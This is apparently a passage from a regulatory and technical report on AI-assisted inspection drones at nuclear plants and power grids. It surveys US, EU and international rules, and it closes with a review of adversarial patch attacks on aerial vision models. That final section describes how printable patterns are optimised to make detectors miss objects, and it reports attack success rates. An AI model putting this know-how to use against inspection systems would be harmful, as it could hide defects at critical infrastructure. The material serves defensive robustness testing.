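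Guards often had little information about the drones reported near nuclear plants. At River Bend in Louisiana, about five dark, unlit drones flew roughly 100 feet above the reactor building in January 2025 and were out of sight within four minutes, according to the log entry quoted in *NRC Records*. At Braidwood in Illinois that September, staff could see only the lights of two drones because of the darkness and altitude, and nobody answered when they called the FAA. At the Three Mile Island site in Pennsylvania, a contractor reported a drone in February 2026 that neither security staff nor state police could find. The NRC log lists these cases as closed but unresolved, and it does not establish who flew the drones or whether any flight was hostile.

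At a site that flies its own drones, guards who see lights above a building may raise an alarm over a routine inspection, or ignore an intruder that arrives when an inspection is due. The inspection team can reduce both risks by giving guards each flight plan in advance and confirming take-off and landing by radio. Guards should also be able to order all the site's drones to land, so that they can treat any aircraft still in the air as an intruder. They should not rely only on a drone's reported position, because GNSS spoofing could make it wrong.

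These arrangements can also affect which systems fall under 73.54. If guards use a computerised flight schedule to decide whether to respond, the schedule supports a security function. The operator would then have good reason to protect the schedule as a critical digital asset, even if the drone's pictures are only advisory.

### Whether drone pictures count as a qualified examination

Another federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.55a, makes parts of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler and pressure vessel code binding on US nuclear plants. Section XI of the code covers inspections during a plant's life. It permits remote visual examination, in which the examiner looks through a camera, if the equipment can show enough detail. One way to demonstrate this is to read small printed characters through the camera.

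For metal containment structures, the regulation lets examiners work from farther away or in dimmer light than usual if they can still detect the conditions they are looking for. A drone's camera could meet this requirement. To show this, the operator would need to photograph a test card from the hovering drone under the site's lighting. A bench test would be weak evidence because vibration, dust and changing distance can blur pictures in flight. The operator would also need to record which surfaces the drone photographed.

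Automated defect detection is harder to fit into these rules because they assume that a qualified person looks at the surface or its image. If a neural network only marks pictures that an examiner views anyway, the person still does the examination. But if the examiner sees only the flagged pictures, as in the hypothetical crack survey, the network has in effect examined the rest, and the camera test does not measure its recall. NRC quality-assurance rules in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 also require qualified personnel and procedures for non-destructive testing of safety-related equipment.

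In 2021 the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) published a recommended practice on qualifying non-destructive testing systems that use machine learning. It builds on ENIQ's established approach, which combines a written technical case with practical trials. For machine learning, the trials need to include defects that were not in the training data, because a model can otherwise score well by memorising its examples.

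Inspection engineers often ask for 95% confidence that a method finds at least 90% of the defects that matter. If a model finds all of $n$ independent test defects, the lowest recall $r$ consistent with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$r^n = 0.05$$

A model with a recall of 0.90 would find 29 defects in a row less than 5% of the time ($0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$), so 29 successes out of 29 meet the standard. To show a recall of 0.95 with the same confidence, the model would have to find 59 out of 59. The test defects have to represent the site's materials and lighting, and they have to be independent, so 29 pictures of the same crack would not be enough. Even a perfect score would not show how the model performs after an attacker has altered its weights.

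The published accounts of drone flights at Sellafield and Fukushima do not describe a drone replacing a required examination, so they provide little evidence on whether one can. The flights are a reason to run a qualification trial, but they do not replace it.

### IAEA guidance and the 2024 AI principles

Outside the United States, many regulators draw on guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its main technical document on computer security at nuclear facilities is NSS 17-T, revised in 2021. It is not binding, but countries can write its approach into their laws and licences. British law, for example, requires nuclear sites to follow security plans approved by the Office for Nuclear Regulation. In October 2024 a court fined Sellafield Ltd £332,500 for breaches of its plan involving its information technology systems.

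NSS 17-T uses a graded approach, which gives stronger protection to functions whose compromise would have worse consequences. The operator assigns each function a security level, commonly from 1 (strictest) to 5 (lightest), then groups systems that need similar protection into zones and controls the data that pass between zones. An advisory drone might belong in a lighter level, but a drone that supports a required safety inspection and the computer that stores its findings would need a stricter one.

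Zones also help the operator control how data moves from the drone to other systems, a problem that a yes-or-no test can hide. A drone might fly through a radiation area and then connect to an office laptop, which may later connect to a maintenance database. Under the graded approach, the operator has to control each transfer of data from a lightly protected zone to a stricter one. The site could, for example, pass pictures through a scanning station and block any traffic in the other direction. NSS 17-T does not set rules specifically for drones, so the operator has to choose the levels and zones.

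In September 2024, the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out principles but creates no new legal duties. The regulators advise developers to consider the consequences of an AI failure and how much autonomy the system has. They also recommend using sound conventional engineering around the AI, considering the people who work with it, and managing the model throughout its life.

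By these principles, a model that suggests pictures for an engineer to review needs less scrutiny than one that decides alone whether a wall is sound. The distinction is useful for drones, but the paper gives no minimum recall, required attack test or acceptable rate of missed defects. Later NRC slides on cyber security list AI and autonomous operations among future topics. The agency described no AI-specific requirement among the cyber security changes in its June 2026 proposal.

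### EU directives and US grid standards

Two EU directives from 2022 cover a wider range of infrastructure, including electricity, gas, water and transport. NIS2 deals with cyber security, and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) deals with other disruptions, from natural disasters to sabotage. Both take effect through national law, so an operator has to check its own country's version.

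NIS2 requires covered organisations to manage risks to the network and information systems they use for their operations or services. Their measures must include incident handling, business continuity, supply-chain security and the secure development and maintenance of systems. A grid company's measures would probably need to cover a drone that helps maintain its lines and the outside firm that trains the drone's model. After a significant incident, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. NIS2 can also apply to electricity production at nuclear plants, although governments may treat some of that work as a matter of national security.

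CER applies to organisations that national authorities have identified as critical. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify them. Each organisation must assess its risks within nine months of being notified and have resilience measures in place within ten months. If an organisation needs drones to find storm damage and restore service, its assessment should consider what happens when they cannot fly. The EU AI Act adds separate duties for some AI systems.

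In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets binding Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the high-voltage grid. The standards exempt systems already covered by a nuclear plant's 73.54 cyber security plan. The central test for whether a device is in scope is whether its loss or misuse could harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. A drone that photographs insulators for later repair would normally fall outside the standards, because a missed crack takes longer than that to cause a fault.

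Other parts of the CIP standards can still apply. If a technician plugs the drone's laptop into a protected substation network for a day, the laptop may count as a "transient cyber asset" and need checks for malicious code. Pictures that reveal how to gain access to control equipment may need protection as sensitive information. A separate NERC standard, FAC-003, requires owners of the lines it covers to inspect them for vegetation at least once each calendar year. A survey like the 77-mile flight in Florida could support that inspection, but an error in its data could leave a tree too close to a wire. Under the 15-minute test, that risk would fall outside the main CIP controls, so the owner would have to manage it through its own hazard analysis.

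The table lists the status of each text and how it applies to inspection drones.

| Text | Status | Application to drones or learned perception |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 73.54 | Binding on US nuclear power plants | By interpretation |
| Regulatory Guide 5.71 | Guidance, unless an approved site plan adopts it | By interpretation |
| NRC proposal of June 2026 | Proposed | Refers to uncrewed aircraft in reports of suspicious activity |
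| 10 CFR 50.55a and Section XI | Binding on US nuclear power plants | Allows remote visual examination, which can include drones by interpretation |
| ENIQ recommended practice | Guidance | Names machine learning in non-destructive testing |
| IAEA NSS 17-T | Guidance, unless national rules adopt it | By interpretation |
| 2024 regulators' paper | Guidance | Names AI, which includes learned perception |
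| NIS2 and CER | Binding through national law | By interpretation |
| NERC CIP | Binding on covered grid companies | By interpretation |

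## Aviation, AI and product rules that the drone must meet

Nuclear and grid rules determine how a site protects its drone and how far it may rely on its images. Other laws determine whether the drone may fly, whether a manufacturer may sell it and what a developer must show about its software. This section uses one quadcopter as an example of how these laws apply together. It is 90 centimetres across and has a top speed of 20 metres per second. It photographs the concrete outside a European reactor building, then follows the plant's transmission line beyond the pilot's sight. One neural network estimates its position and finds obstacles, and another marks cracks and damaged insulators. An American plant wants to buy the same model.

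As of December 2026, aviation law affects the navigation network because a navigation error can endanger people. It barely affects the defect network, which the EU's AI Act is more likely to cover.

### The EU specific category and SORA

EU law sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. The "open" category covers low-risk flights, generally within the pilot's sight, and requires no authorisation. The "certified" category covers the riskiest flights, which are regulated much like crewed aircraft. An inspection beyond the pilot's sight usually falls into the "specific" category between them. The operator needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority for such a flight, unless it fits a published standard scenario.

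To get an operational authorisation, operators usually carry out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The current EU version is in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. EASA treats SORA as one acceptable way to comply, so an operator may propose another.

SORA's target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. The operator first marks out the space where the drone will fly and adds a buffer where it might fall, normally at least as wide as the maximum flying height. The ground risk class depends on the highest population density in that area and on the drone's size and top speed. An air risk class from a to d reflects how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft. The two classes determine a specific assurance and integrity level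 (SAIL) from I to VI.

The table applies EASA's method to the example drone, assuming air risk class b, where meetings with crewed aircraft are unlikely but possible.

| Most populated ground below | Ground risk class | SAIL | Evidence about the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant site with only participants present | 1 | II | Mostly declarations by the designer |
| Farmland, under 50 people per km² | 3 | II | Mostly declarations by the designer |
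| Scattered homes, under 500 per km² | 4 | III | Mostly declarations by the designer |
| Suburb, under 5,000 per km² | 5 | IV | A verification report from EASA |

One suburb along the line therefore raises the whole flight from SAIL II to SAIL IV. The operator could end the flight before the suburb, or claim credit for the shelter that houses give people inside. That credit lowers the ground risk class by one or two points. Plant workers can also change the result, because they count as participants only if they have explicitly agreed to take part and accepted the risk, so a fence alone does not put the site in the first row.

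The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover the drone's design, maintenance, radio link and crew. SORA grades each measure by its "robustness", which combines how much the measure reduces risk with how good the evidence for it is. A drone can meet an objective at high robustness in this sense even if nobody has tested its neural networks against glare or attack.

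### Turning SORA's numbers into a demand on navigation

SORA does set numbers, but for the whole operation. At SAIL IV the operation may lose control less than once in 10,000 flight hours, and at SAIL VI less than once in a million. Up to SAIL III, a designer can support several objectives with test flights alone. EASA asks for at least 30 hours without a failure at SAIL I, 300 at SAIL II and 3,000 at SAIL III. If a drone loses control at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing no loss in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

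$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

so 3,000 clean hours support a rate below one loss in 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. SAIL IV would take 30,000 hours, and EASA does not consider the method feasible from that level up.

The test flights must match the operator's flights, including conditions at the edge of what the drone can handle, and the designer must confirm that later configuration changes do not undermine the result. Retraining the navigation network would presumably count as such a change. A supplier that sends new weights every month might never finish 3,000 hours with one version.

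None of these rates translates directly into a recall. At 15 measurements a second, the Klagenfurt network's recall of about 96% would mean about 2,000 misses an hour with one insulator in view, but the drone's filter can bridge short gaps. With a constant acceleration error of 0.1 m/s², the drone would drift through its 3.3 metres of clearance after about eight seconds without a correction, or about 120 missed images in a row. Such a run would almost never happen if misses were independent, but low sun can cause 120 consecutive misses. For a SORA argument, the team therefore needs to know how often long gaps occur, which average recall does not show.

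Some of the design objectives apply to this problem indirectly. At SAIL II, if the designer or the authority identifies a novel or complex feature with little operating experience, the designer should explain in writing how the drone copes with that feature's probable failures. A navigation network could well count as such a feature. From SAIL III upwards, the designer also needs evidence that the drone limits the effects of the environmental conditions listed in its flight manual. A careful designer would list low sun and dust among them.

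SORA also requires containment, which keeps a drone that has lost control from flying into neighbouring areas. For the example drone, low containment is normally enough unless a very large crowd gathers within a kilometre. Low containment requires the chance of leaving the planned airspace to stay below one in 1,000 per flight hour. At the stricter levels, no single failure may take the drone beyond its ground buffer, and software that could directly cause this must follow a recognised development standard. The designer can meet the single-failure requirement with an independent system that ends the flight, which would also keep the neural network out of the safety argument for containment.

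At a power plant, however, ending the flight may drop the drone onto a transformer. SORA does not cover damage to critical infrastructure, which EASA leaves to a separate risk assessment made with the organisation responsible for the site. An authorisation therefore shows that the flight is acceptably safe for bystanders and crewed aircraft, but it is not approval to fly near live equipment.

### Cyber security in EU drone rules

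The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of aviation regulators, wrote SORA and included detailed cyber security requirements in version 2.5. EASA removed these requirements from the EU version because it found them "insufficiently proportionate", according to its *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). EASA still recommends assessing cyber vulnerabilities, particularly above SAIL III.

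That threshold is poorly suited to inspection drones. The SAIL measures danger to bystanders and crewed aircraft, so clearing people from a nuclear site lowers it without making the site less attractive to an attacker. The example drone would be below the threshold on the plant site and over farmland. National authorities may consider cyber security as an additional harm, but they don't all have to treat it the same way. The UK has its own version of SORA, and its regulator, the CAA, considered the JARUS extension and then produced *Guidance on Cyber Safety Objectives for Specific Category Operations* (2025) to advise operators.

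The EU also has general information-security rules for aviation, known as Part-IS. According to JD Supra's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*, they took effect in October 2025 or February 2026, depending on the organisation, and cover maintenance companies, air operators and air navigation providers. "Air operators" here means airlines and similar certificate holders. The rules also cover companies that provide traffic services for drones, but do not list ordinary drone operators in the specific category. The inspection team's stronger cyber duties will usually come from NIS2 or the site's nuclear licence.

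### Part 107 and the unfinished Part 108 rule

In the United States, the example drone would fly under Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules. Part 107 requires the pilot or a visual observer to keep the drone in sight, and most commercial operators need an individual waiver to fly farther, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Applicants must persuade the FAA that the flight will be safe, and the FAA can attach conditions to each waiver. Part 107 sets no accuracy standard for navigation networks.

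In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace case-by-case waivers with rules permitting routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists infrastructure inspection among the intended uses. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, drones would stay at or below 400 feet and take off from sites with controlled access, and the proposal includes cyber security requirements. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet FAA-accepted standards, which could give industry standards for machine learning much more weight than they have under Part 107.

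The most disputed part of the proposal would generally give a drone the right of way over a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position. Exceptions include the busy airspace around larger airports (Class B and C) and aircraft taking off or landing, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026). A drone needs only a radio receiver to give way to an aircraft that broadcasts. In Class B or C airspace, it might have to use a camera or radar to spot an aircraft that does not, and the accuracy of its perception would then affect the safety of people outside the site.

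The FAA's Part 108 rule is late. The agency reopened the comment period in January 2026 and sent the final text to the White House for review on 10 July, as Harrison reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026). The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Pete Meachum, the Department of Transportation's chief of staff, has said that the final rule will closely resemble what is already public and that the department took extra time to avoid tying it to particular technologies, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

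An American operator should therefore plan on a Part 107 waiver for now. After the FAA publishes Part 108, the operator will still need approval under it and a drone that meets accepted standards. The proposed rule would also limit eligible drones to those made in the United States or in countries with a suitable airworthiness agreement, so some existing fleets might not qualify.

### What changes when the drone flies only indoors

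Most of these aviation rules do not apply to a drone that flies only inside a closed building. EASA's guidance excludes indoor flights from the EU drone regulation and extends the exclusion to closed spaces such as tanks and mines, if the drone is very unlikely to escape into the open air. The FAA likewise does not regulate flights inside a building. If EU or US law applied at Fukushima or Sellafield, a flight through the Fukushima reactor building or a closed cell at Sellafield would need no SORA or Part 107 waiver.

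The exemption depends on the enclosure. If a turbine hall's large doors are open during an outage, the operator should close them, fit a net, or treat the flight as outdoor. Worker-safety law, the plant's nuclear licence and rules on product sales still apply.

Indoor drones cannot use satellite navigation and fly close to equipment, so they often depend more on perception than outdoor drones do. No aviation authority reviews their navigation before they fly, so the plant has to do this itself. SORA is a reasonable template for the review if the plant assesses the risk to workers instead of bystanders and adds the risk of damage to equipment.

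### EASA's work on AI trustworthiness

EASA has been developing guidance on machine learning since 2020. Its 2024 concept paper divides AI in aviation into three levels. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 works in a team with a person, and level 3 acts with little or no human involvement. EASA asks developers to define the operational design domain, which is the conditions in which the network is meant to work, and show that the training and test data cover it. It calls the resulting chain of evidence "learning assurance". It also expects developers to explain the network's output to its users and to reduce the risk that remains after testing.

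In November 2025 EASA turned part of this work into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. It covers levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply the approach to particular fields of aviation. On the example drone, a network that warns the pilot of a cable is at level 1. If the same network steers around the cable with nobody supervising, it may be at level 3, which the first proposal does not cover.

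Under EASA's approach, the developer sets the performance targets, starting from an assessment of what would happen if the network failed. EASA does not set a minimum recall for all obstacle detectors. A single minimum would make little sense, because a drone with lidar that also detects obstacles can tolerate more camera errors than one without. But two developers could set very different targets for similar drones, and the authority would have to judge each developer's argument.

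### The AI Act, applied step by step

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, and each of the drone's networks must be assessed separately. The navigation network is part of an aircraft, and the Act lists the EU's basic aviation law, including its provisions on unmanned aircraft, in Section B of Annex I. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in that section. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI, which is one purpose of EASA's proposal.

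Even this indirect route applies only if the navigation network is a safety component and the drone needs an independent conformity assessment under aviation law. A drone with a type certificate at SAIL V or VI would meet the second condition, but one that flies on its designer's declaration at SAIL II probably would not, so its network would not be high-risk by this route.

Annex III is the relevant text for the defect network. It classes AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, and give water pressure monitoring as an example. Components used solely for cyber security do not count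 as safety components.

Under this description, a model that triggers the shutdown of a damaged line is probably a safety component, while one that only helps engineers choose where to put scaffolding probably is not. A model whose report of no defects leads the plant to skip an examination is harder to classify. Its failure could allow a wall to deteriorate, but only over years, and lawyers could disagree about whether that harm is direct enough. The question is similar to the one about critical digital assets under US nuclear rules, and a plant that gives the two regulators different answers should expect to explain why.

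There is also an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only carry out a preparatory task. A model that sorts pictures before an engineer looks at all of them might qualify. The case for the exception is much weaker if the engineer sees only the flagged pictures. The provider, normally the company that develops the model or sells it under its own name, must document why it claims the exception. A grid company that trains its own model is both the provider and the user.

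Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both internal and in its surroundings. The Act lists backup and fail-safe plans as options for achieving this. Where appropriate, the provider must also prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

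These duties match several rows in the hazard table for the crack survey, including the adversarial patch and the poisoned update. But the rules set no number for "appropriate", so a provider could declare a recall of 0.80 and comply if it could justify that figure for the intended use. The declaration still helps a buyer, who can ask whether the figure was measured on clean pictures or on pictures with dust, glare and attacks.

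None of this binds the defect network yet. The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A plant that buys a model in 2027 and wants it to meet Article 15 should put the requirements in the contract.

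### The Cyber Resilience Act and its aviation exclusion

The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements sold in the EU, including the remote computing they depend on. It excludes products certified under the EU's basic aviation law, such as drones with a type certificate. Most inspection drones have no such certificate, and the Act covers those sold on the basis of the designer's own declaration. Whether it applies at SAIL IV is less clear, because EASA issues a design verification report rather than a type certificate. The manufacturer would be safer to assume that it does.

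The Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027. From then, the manufacturer must assess cyber risks, sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. It must also protect stored data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes, which should include changes to the weights of both neural networks. Unlike the aviation rules, the Act also applies to drones used only indoors.

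One duty already applies to manufacturers, who since 11 September 2026 have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. An operator that wants to hear about a vulnerability just as quickly should make that a condition of purchase.

A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and whose declaration of conformity shows the required level of protection, also satisfies the cyber security part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The article's accuracy and robustness requirements must still be met separately, because encrypting a model and signing its updates does not help it recognise a crack under fresh paint.

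### US limits on foreign-made drones

In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, which names equipment it considers a risk to national security. New models on the list cannot get the radio authorisation needed for sale in the United States. The decision let operators keep flying drones they already owned and let shops keep selling models the FCC had already authorised. In January 2026 the FCC exempted some drones until 1 January 2027, including those on a list approved by the Defense Department and those with enough American content.

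The decision covers drones from every foreign country, including Flyability's Swiss drones, although public debate has mostly concerned Chinese ones. An operator may keep flying an authorised model but be unable to buy its successor. The limit works through the drone's radio, so it also affects drones flown indoors. A separate law, the American Security Drone Act, restricts federal agencies and the use of federal money for drones from certain countries, including China, so a utility with a federal grant needs to check the grant's terms.

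A drone's country of origin is a poor guide to whether it can withstand an adversarial patch, a false signal or a bit flip. A plant that switches to an American-made drone for legal reasons has to repeat its perception tests, because the replacement may have a different camera and an untested vision model. Keeping an old fleet without replacing it is also a problem, because cameras wear out in radiation areas and the supplier may stop fixing the software.

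### Standards for machine learning in aircraft

Conventional aviation software standards rely on engineers being able to trace each line of code to a written requirement, which nobody can do for the weights of a neural network. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, set out to address this problem with a joint document, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

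Work on ED-324 began in 2019, and by the end of 2025 it had missed several planned publication dates. The drafts describe a process that runs from requirements for the model and its data, through training, to a check that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one the developer tested. This check matters for drones because developers often shrink a network to fit the companion computer, as the Klagenfurt team did. The drafts concentrate on models that stop learning before they enter service. They call for more evidence when a failure would be more serious, but the developer's safety assessment sets the required accuracy. Compliance has legal weight only once a regulator accepts the published text, so when a supplier claims to "follow ED-324", it is worth asking which version it followed and who checked.

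The published standard ASTM F3269 (2021 edition) describes run-time assurance for complex functions that engineers may be unable to verify fully. A simpler, well-tested monitor switches control to a backup when the drone nears a safety limit. The developer sets the limits and must show that the monitor and the backup are dependable. ASTM standards are voluntary until a regulator, a contract or a declaration of compliance adopts them.

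For the example drone, F3269 suits navigation, because engineers can define a minimum distance from a wire and measure it with a second sensor. It offers little for the defect network, since no simple in-flight monitor can detect when the network has missed a crack in a wall.

### What each rule demands of perception

| Rule | Who must comply | What it demands of perception | Does it set a number for perception? |
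|---|---|---|---|
| EU drone regulation with SORA 2.5 | Operator, with evidence from the designer | Navigation errors must not cause too many losses of control | No, only rates for the whole operation |
| FAA Part 107 | Operator and pilot | Nothing specific, though a waiver may add conditions | No |
| FAA Part 108 (not final) | Operator and manufacturer | Ability to detect and avoid other aircraft | Depends on the final rule and accepted standards |
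| EASA proposal on AI trustworthiness | Developers, once aviation rules adopt it | Representative data and evidence that the model works in its defined conditions | No, the developer sets targets |
| AI Act, Article 15 (not yet applicable) | Provider of a high-risk system | Appropriate accuracy and resilience to faults and attacks | No, the provider declares its own figure |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer, importer and distributor | Protection of models and data against tampering | No |
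| FCC Covered List | Companies seeking radio authorisation | Nothing | No |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Anyone who adopts it | A documented process for data, training and testing | No, the safety assessment sets targets |
| ASTM F3269 | Anyone who adopts it | A monitor and backup for functions that are hard to verify | No, the developer sets limits |

No rule already in force for this drone sets a minimum recall, a maximum position error or an attack that the model must withstand. The closest thing to a pass mark for defects is the 90% recall that inspection engineers often ask for, and a site may need more. If a survey area contains 5 real defects and the plant accepts an average of one missed defect in ten surveys, or 0.1 per survey, the model needs a recall of $1 - 0.1/5 = 0.98$. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to find all of 149 independent test defects. The plant would need another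 such test for each disturbance it wants to cover, such as dust or an adversarial patch.

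## Testing the vision model against manipulated scenes

A plant can't use tests with dust or random image noise to predict how its crack detector will respond to an adversarial patch, because an attacker designs the patch to make the model err. Two studies from 2026 measured how printed patterns affect models that process overhead images, but both used vehicles rather than cracks or insulators.

### Why small changes can add up

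A network turns a picture into a score, such as its confidence that a box contains a crack. If someone changes the picture $x$ by a small amount $\delta$, the score $s$ changes by roughly

$$s(x+\delta) - s(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $g_i$ is the score's sensitivity to value $i$. A colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels contains 1,228,800 values. Suppose that changing any one of them across its full range would move the score by only 0.0001. Random changes of 1% mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.001. If every 1% change pushes the score in the same direction, the total is 1.2, which is more than the whole scale from 0 to 1. Real networks are not this simple, but the example shows how a model can pass a noise test and still fail after a change too small for a person to notice.

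A patch covers far fewer pixels but can change each of them as much as the ink allows. The attacker can't edit the drone's pictures, so the pattern has to keep working as the drone moves and the light changes. The attacker therefore looks for the pattern that works best on average:

$$\delta^{\star} = \arg\min_{\delta \in P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\theta,\,d,\,\ell}\big[\, s\big(A(x,\delta,\theta,d,\ell)\big) \big]$$

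Here $\delta$ is the pattern and $P$ is the set of patterns that a printer can produce. $A$ is the picture that the camera would take of scene $x$ with the pattern in it, from angle $\theta$ and distance $d$ in light $\ell$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all of these. To cause a false alarm, the attacker would seek the highest average score instead of the lowest. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), it helps attacks keep working when physical conditions change.

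### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can directly calculate how sensitive its output is to changes in the image. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, assume such an attacker because many detectors are built from open-source code and defenders need to know the worst case.

An attacker without the weights can send the model pictures and study its outputs, or design a pattern that fools a similar model and hope that it also fools this one. Such an attacker may not be much weaker than one who has the weights, because a copy made with the automated tools that INL tested can serve as the similar model.

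### Patterns on and around parked cars

Du and colleagues placed printed patterns on car roofs or in strips on the ground around the cars. They filmed one street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They then ran the videos through a YOLOv3 detector trained on overhead pictures of cars and measured its objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object.

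Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part of this work in June by pasting patterns into the street pictures, and also tried a layout with strips on only two sides of the car. Their table of physical results cites Du and colleagues, and its scores and frame counts match the 2021 ones exactly. The two papers therefore provide only one physical experiment, with three cars.

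| Position of the pattern | Score reduction, digital (2021) | Score reduction, digital (2026) | Score reduction, physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, 40 m | 71% | 73% | 66–80% |
| Ground around the car, 40 m | 81% | 86% | 25–57% |
| Roof, 60 m | 88% | Not tested | 25–79% |

The digital figures average each car's relative fall in score, while the physical ones compare average scores from separate videos, so the columns are only roughly comparable. At 40 metres, the roof patterns worked almost as well printed as they did digitally. The strips on the ground were the most effective pattern in the digital tests but the least effective outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement and changes in viewpoint disturb a pattern around a car more than one fixed to it.

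The result can depend heavily on the setting. In sunlight, roof patterns cut the white car's score by 72% at 40 metres and by 25% at 60 metres. Distance may explain the gap, but the cameras, scenes and patterns also differed.

A detector can still report a car after its score drops. If the detector gives a clean car 0.9 and reports everything above 0.5, the score has to fall by more than 44% before the detector misses the car. Nine of the eleven physical averages exceed this, and the other two are both about 25%.

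Random patterns also lowered the scores, by 51%, when Du and colleagues pasted them onto cars in the car park. They did not print a random pattern for the outdoor test. Two of the three cars at 60 metres lost no more than 51%, so a printed random pattern might have worked as well as the optimised one on those two.

Woo and Lee also report mAP, which was 0.56 on clean pictures, 0.06 with an optimised roof pattern and 0.20 with a random one. The random pattern therefore caused about 72% as large a fall as the optimised one, although they attribute the fall mainly to the optimised design. The equivalent figure was 59% for strips around the car and 37% for strips on two sides. Simulated rain, fog and other weather lowered mAP from 0.56 to 0.34 without any pattern.

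The two measures can rank attacks differently. In all six comparisons, patterns optimised under simulated weather reduced objectness less than the other patterns did, but reduced mAP more. Operators who want to know how many cracks the model will miss should measure recall directly.

### Printable patterns against 11 models

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) ran most of the tests for their September study, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, in a simulated city. They designed roof patterns on seven vehicles and measured the patterns' effect on three others, in 2,534 views from 19 to 63 metres up. Four of the 11 models they tested were detectors, which draw boxes around vehicles. Six were segmentation models, which label every pixel, and one, CLIPSeg, segments whatever a text prompt describes.

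The team printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, which came out on average 46% less vivid than requested. It then compared patterns limited to the measured colours with patterns from a generic palette. Over three repeated runs, the measured colours made the attack stronger on three of the six segmentation models and weaker on CLIPSeg and two of the four detectors. Defenders therefore can't count on a printer's limited range of colours to protect their model.

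An attack counted as a success if the model detected the vehicle in the clean picture but failed to detect it in the manipulated one. The team also tested an ordinary decal of the same size, with no optimised pattern. The table gives success rates from one run with printable colours.

| Model | Type | Optimised pattern | Ordinary decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 0.768 | 0.173 |
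| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 0.127 | 0.001 |
| SegFormer-B2 | Segmentation | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a car" | Text-prompted segmentation | 0.433 | 0.326 |
| RetinaNet | Detector | 0.051 | 0.034 |
| FCOS | Detector | 0.053 | 0.049 |

The optimised pattern never beat the ordinary decal by more than 0.026 on the detectors, with either palette. An ordinary decal alone made CLIPSeg lose about a third of the vehicles. DeepLabv3 had found only 27% of the vehicles in clean pictures, so the rate that makes it look by far the most vulnerable is based on a small and perhaps unusual group.

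The team had white-box access to SegFormer-B0 and RetinaNet and attacked the other models in the table by transfer, using patterns made for a different model. To measure how much effectiveness an attack loses in transfer, it also attacked two related models directly and then tested each model's pattern on the other. After subtracting the ordinary decal's effect, attack success fell from 0.152 to 0.060 on one model and from 0.056 to 0.032 on the other. These are single runs, but they suggest that keeping the weights secret reduces the risk but does not remove it.

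The first direct attack on one of these models scored only 0.002 after the same subtraction, which would suggest that the model was almost immune. Shrestha and colleagues traced the low score to a fault in their own optimisation, and after they fixed it, the attack scored 0.056.

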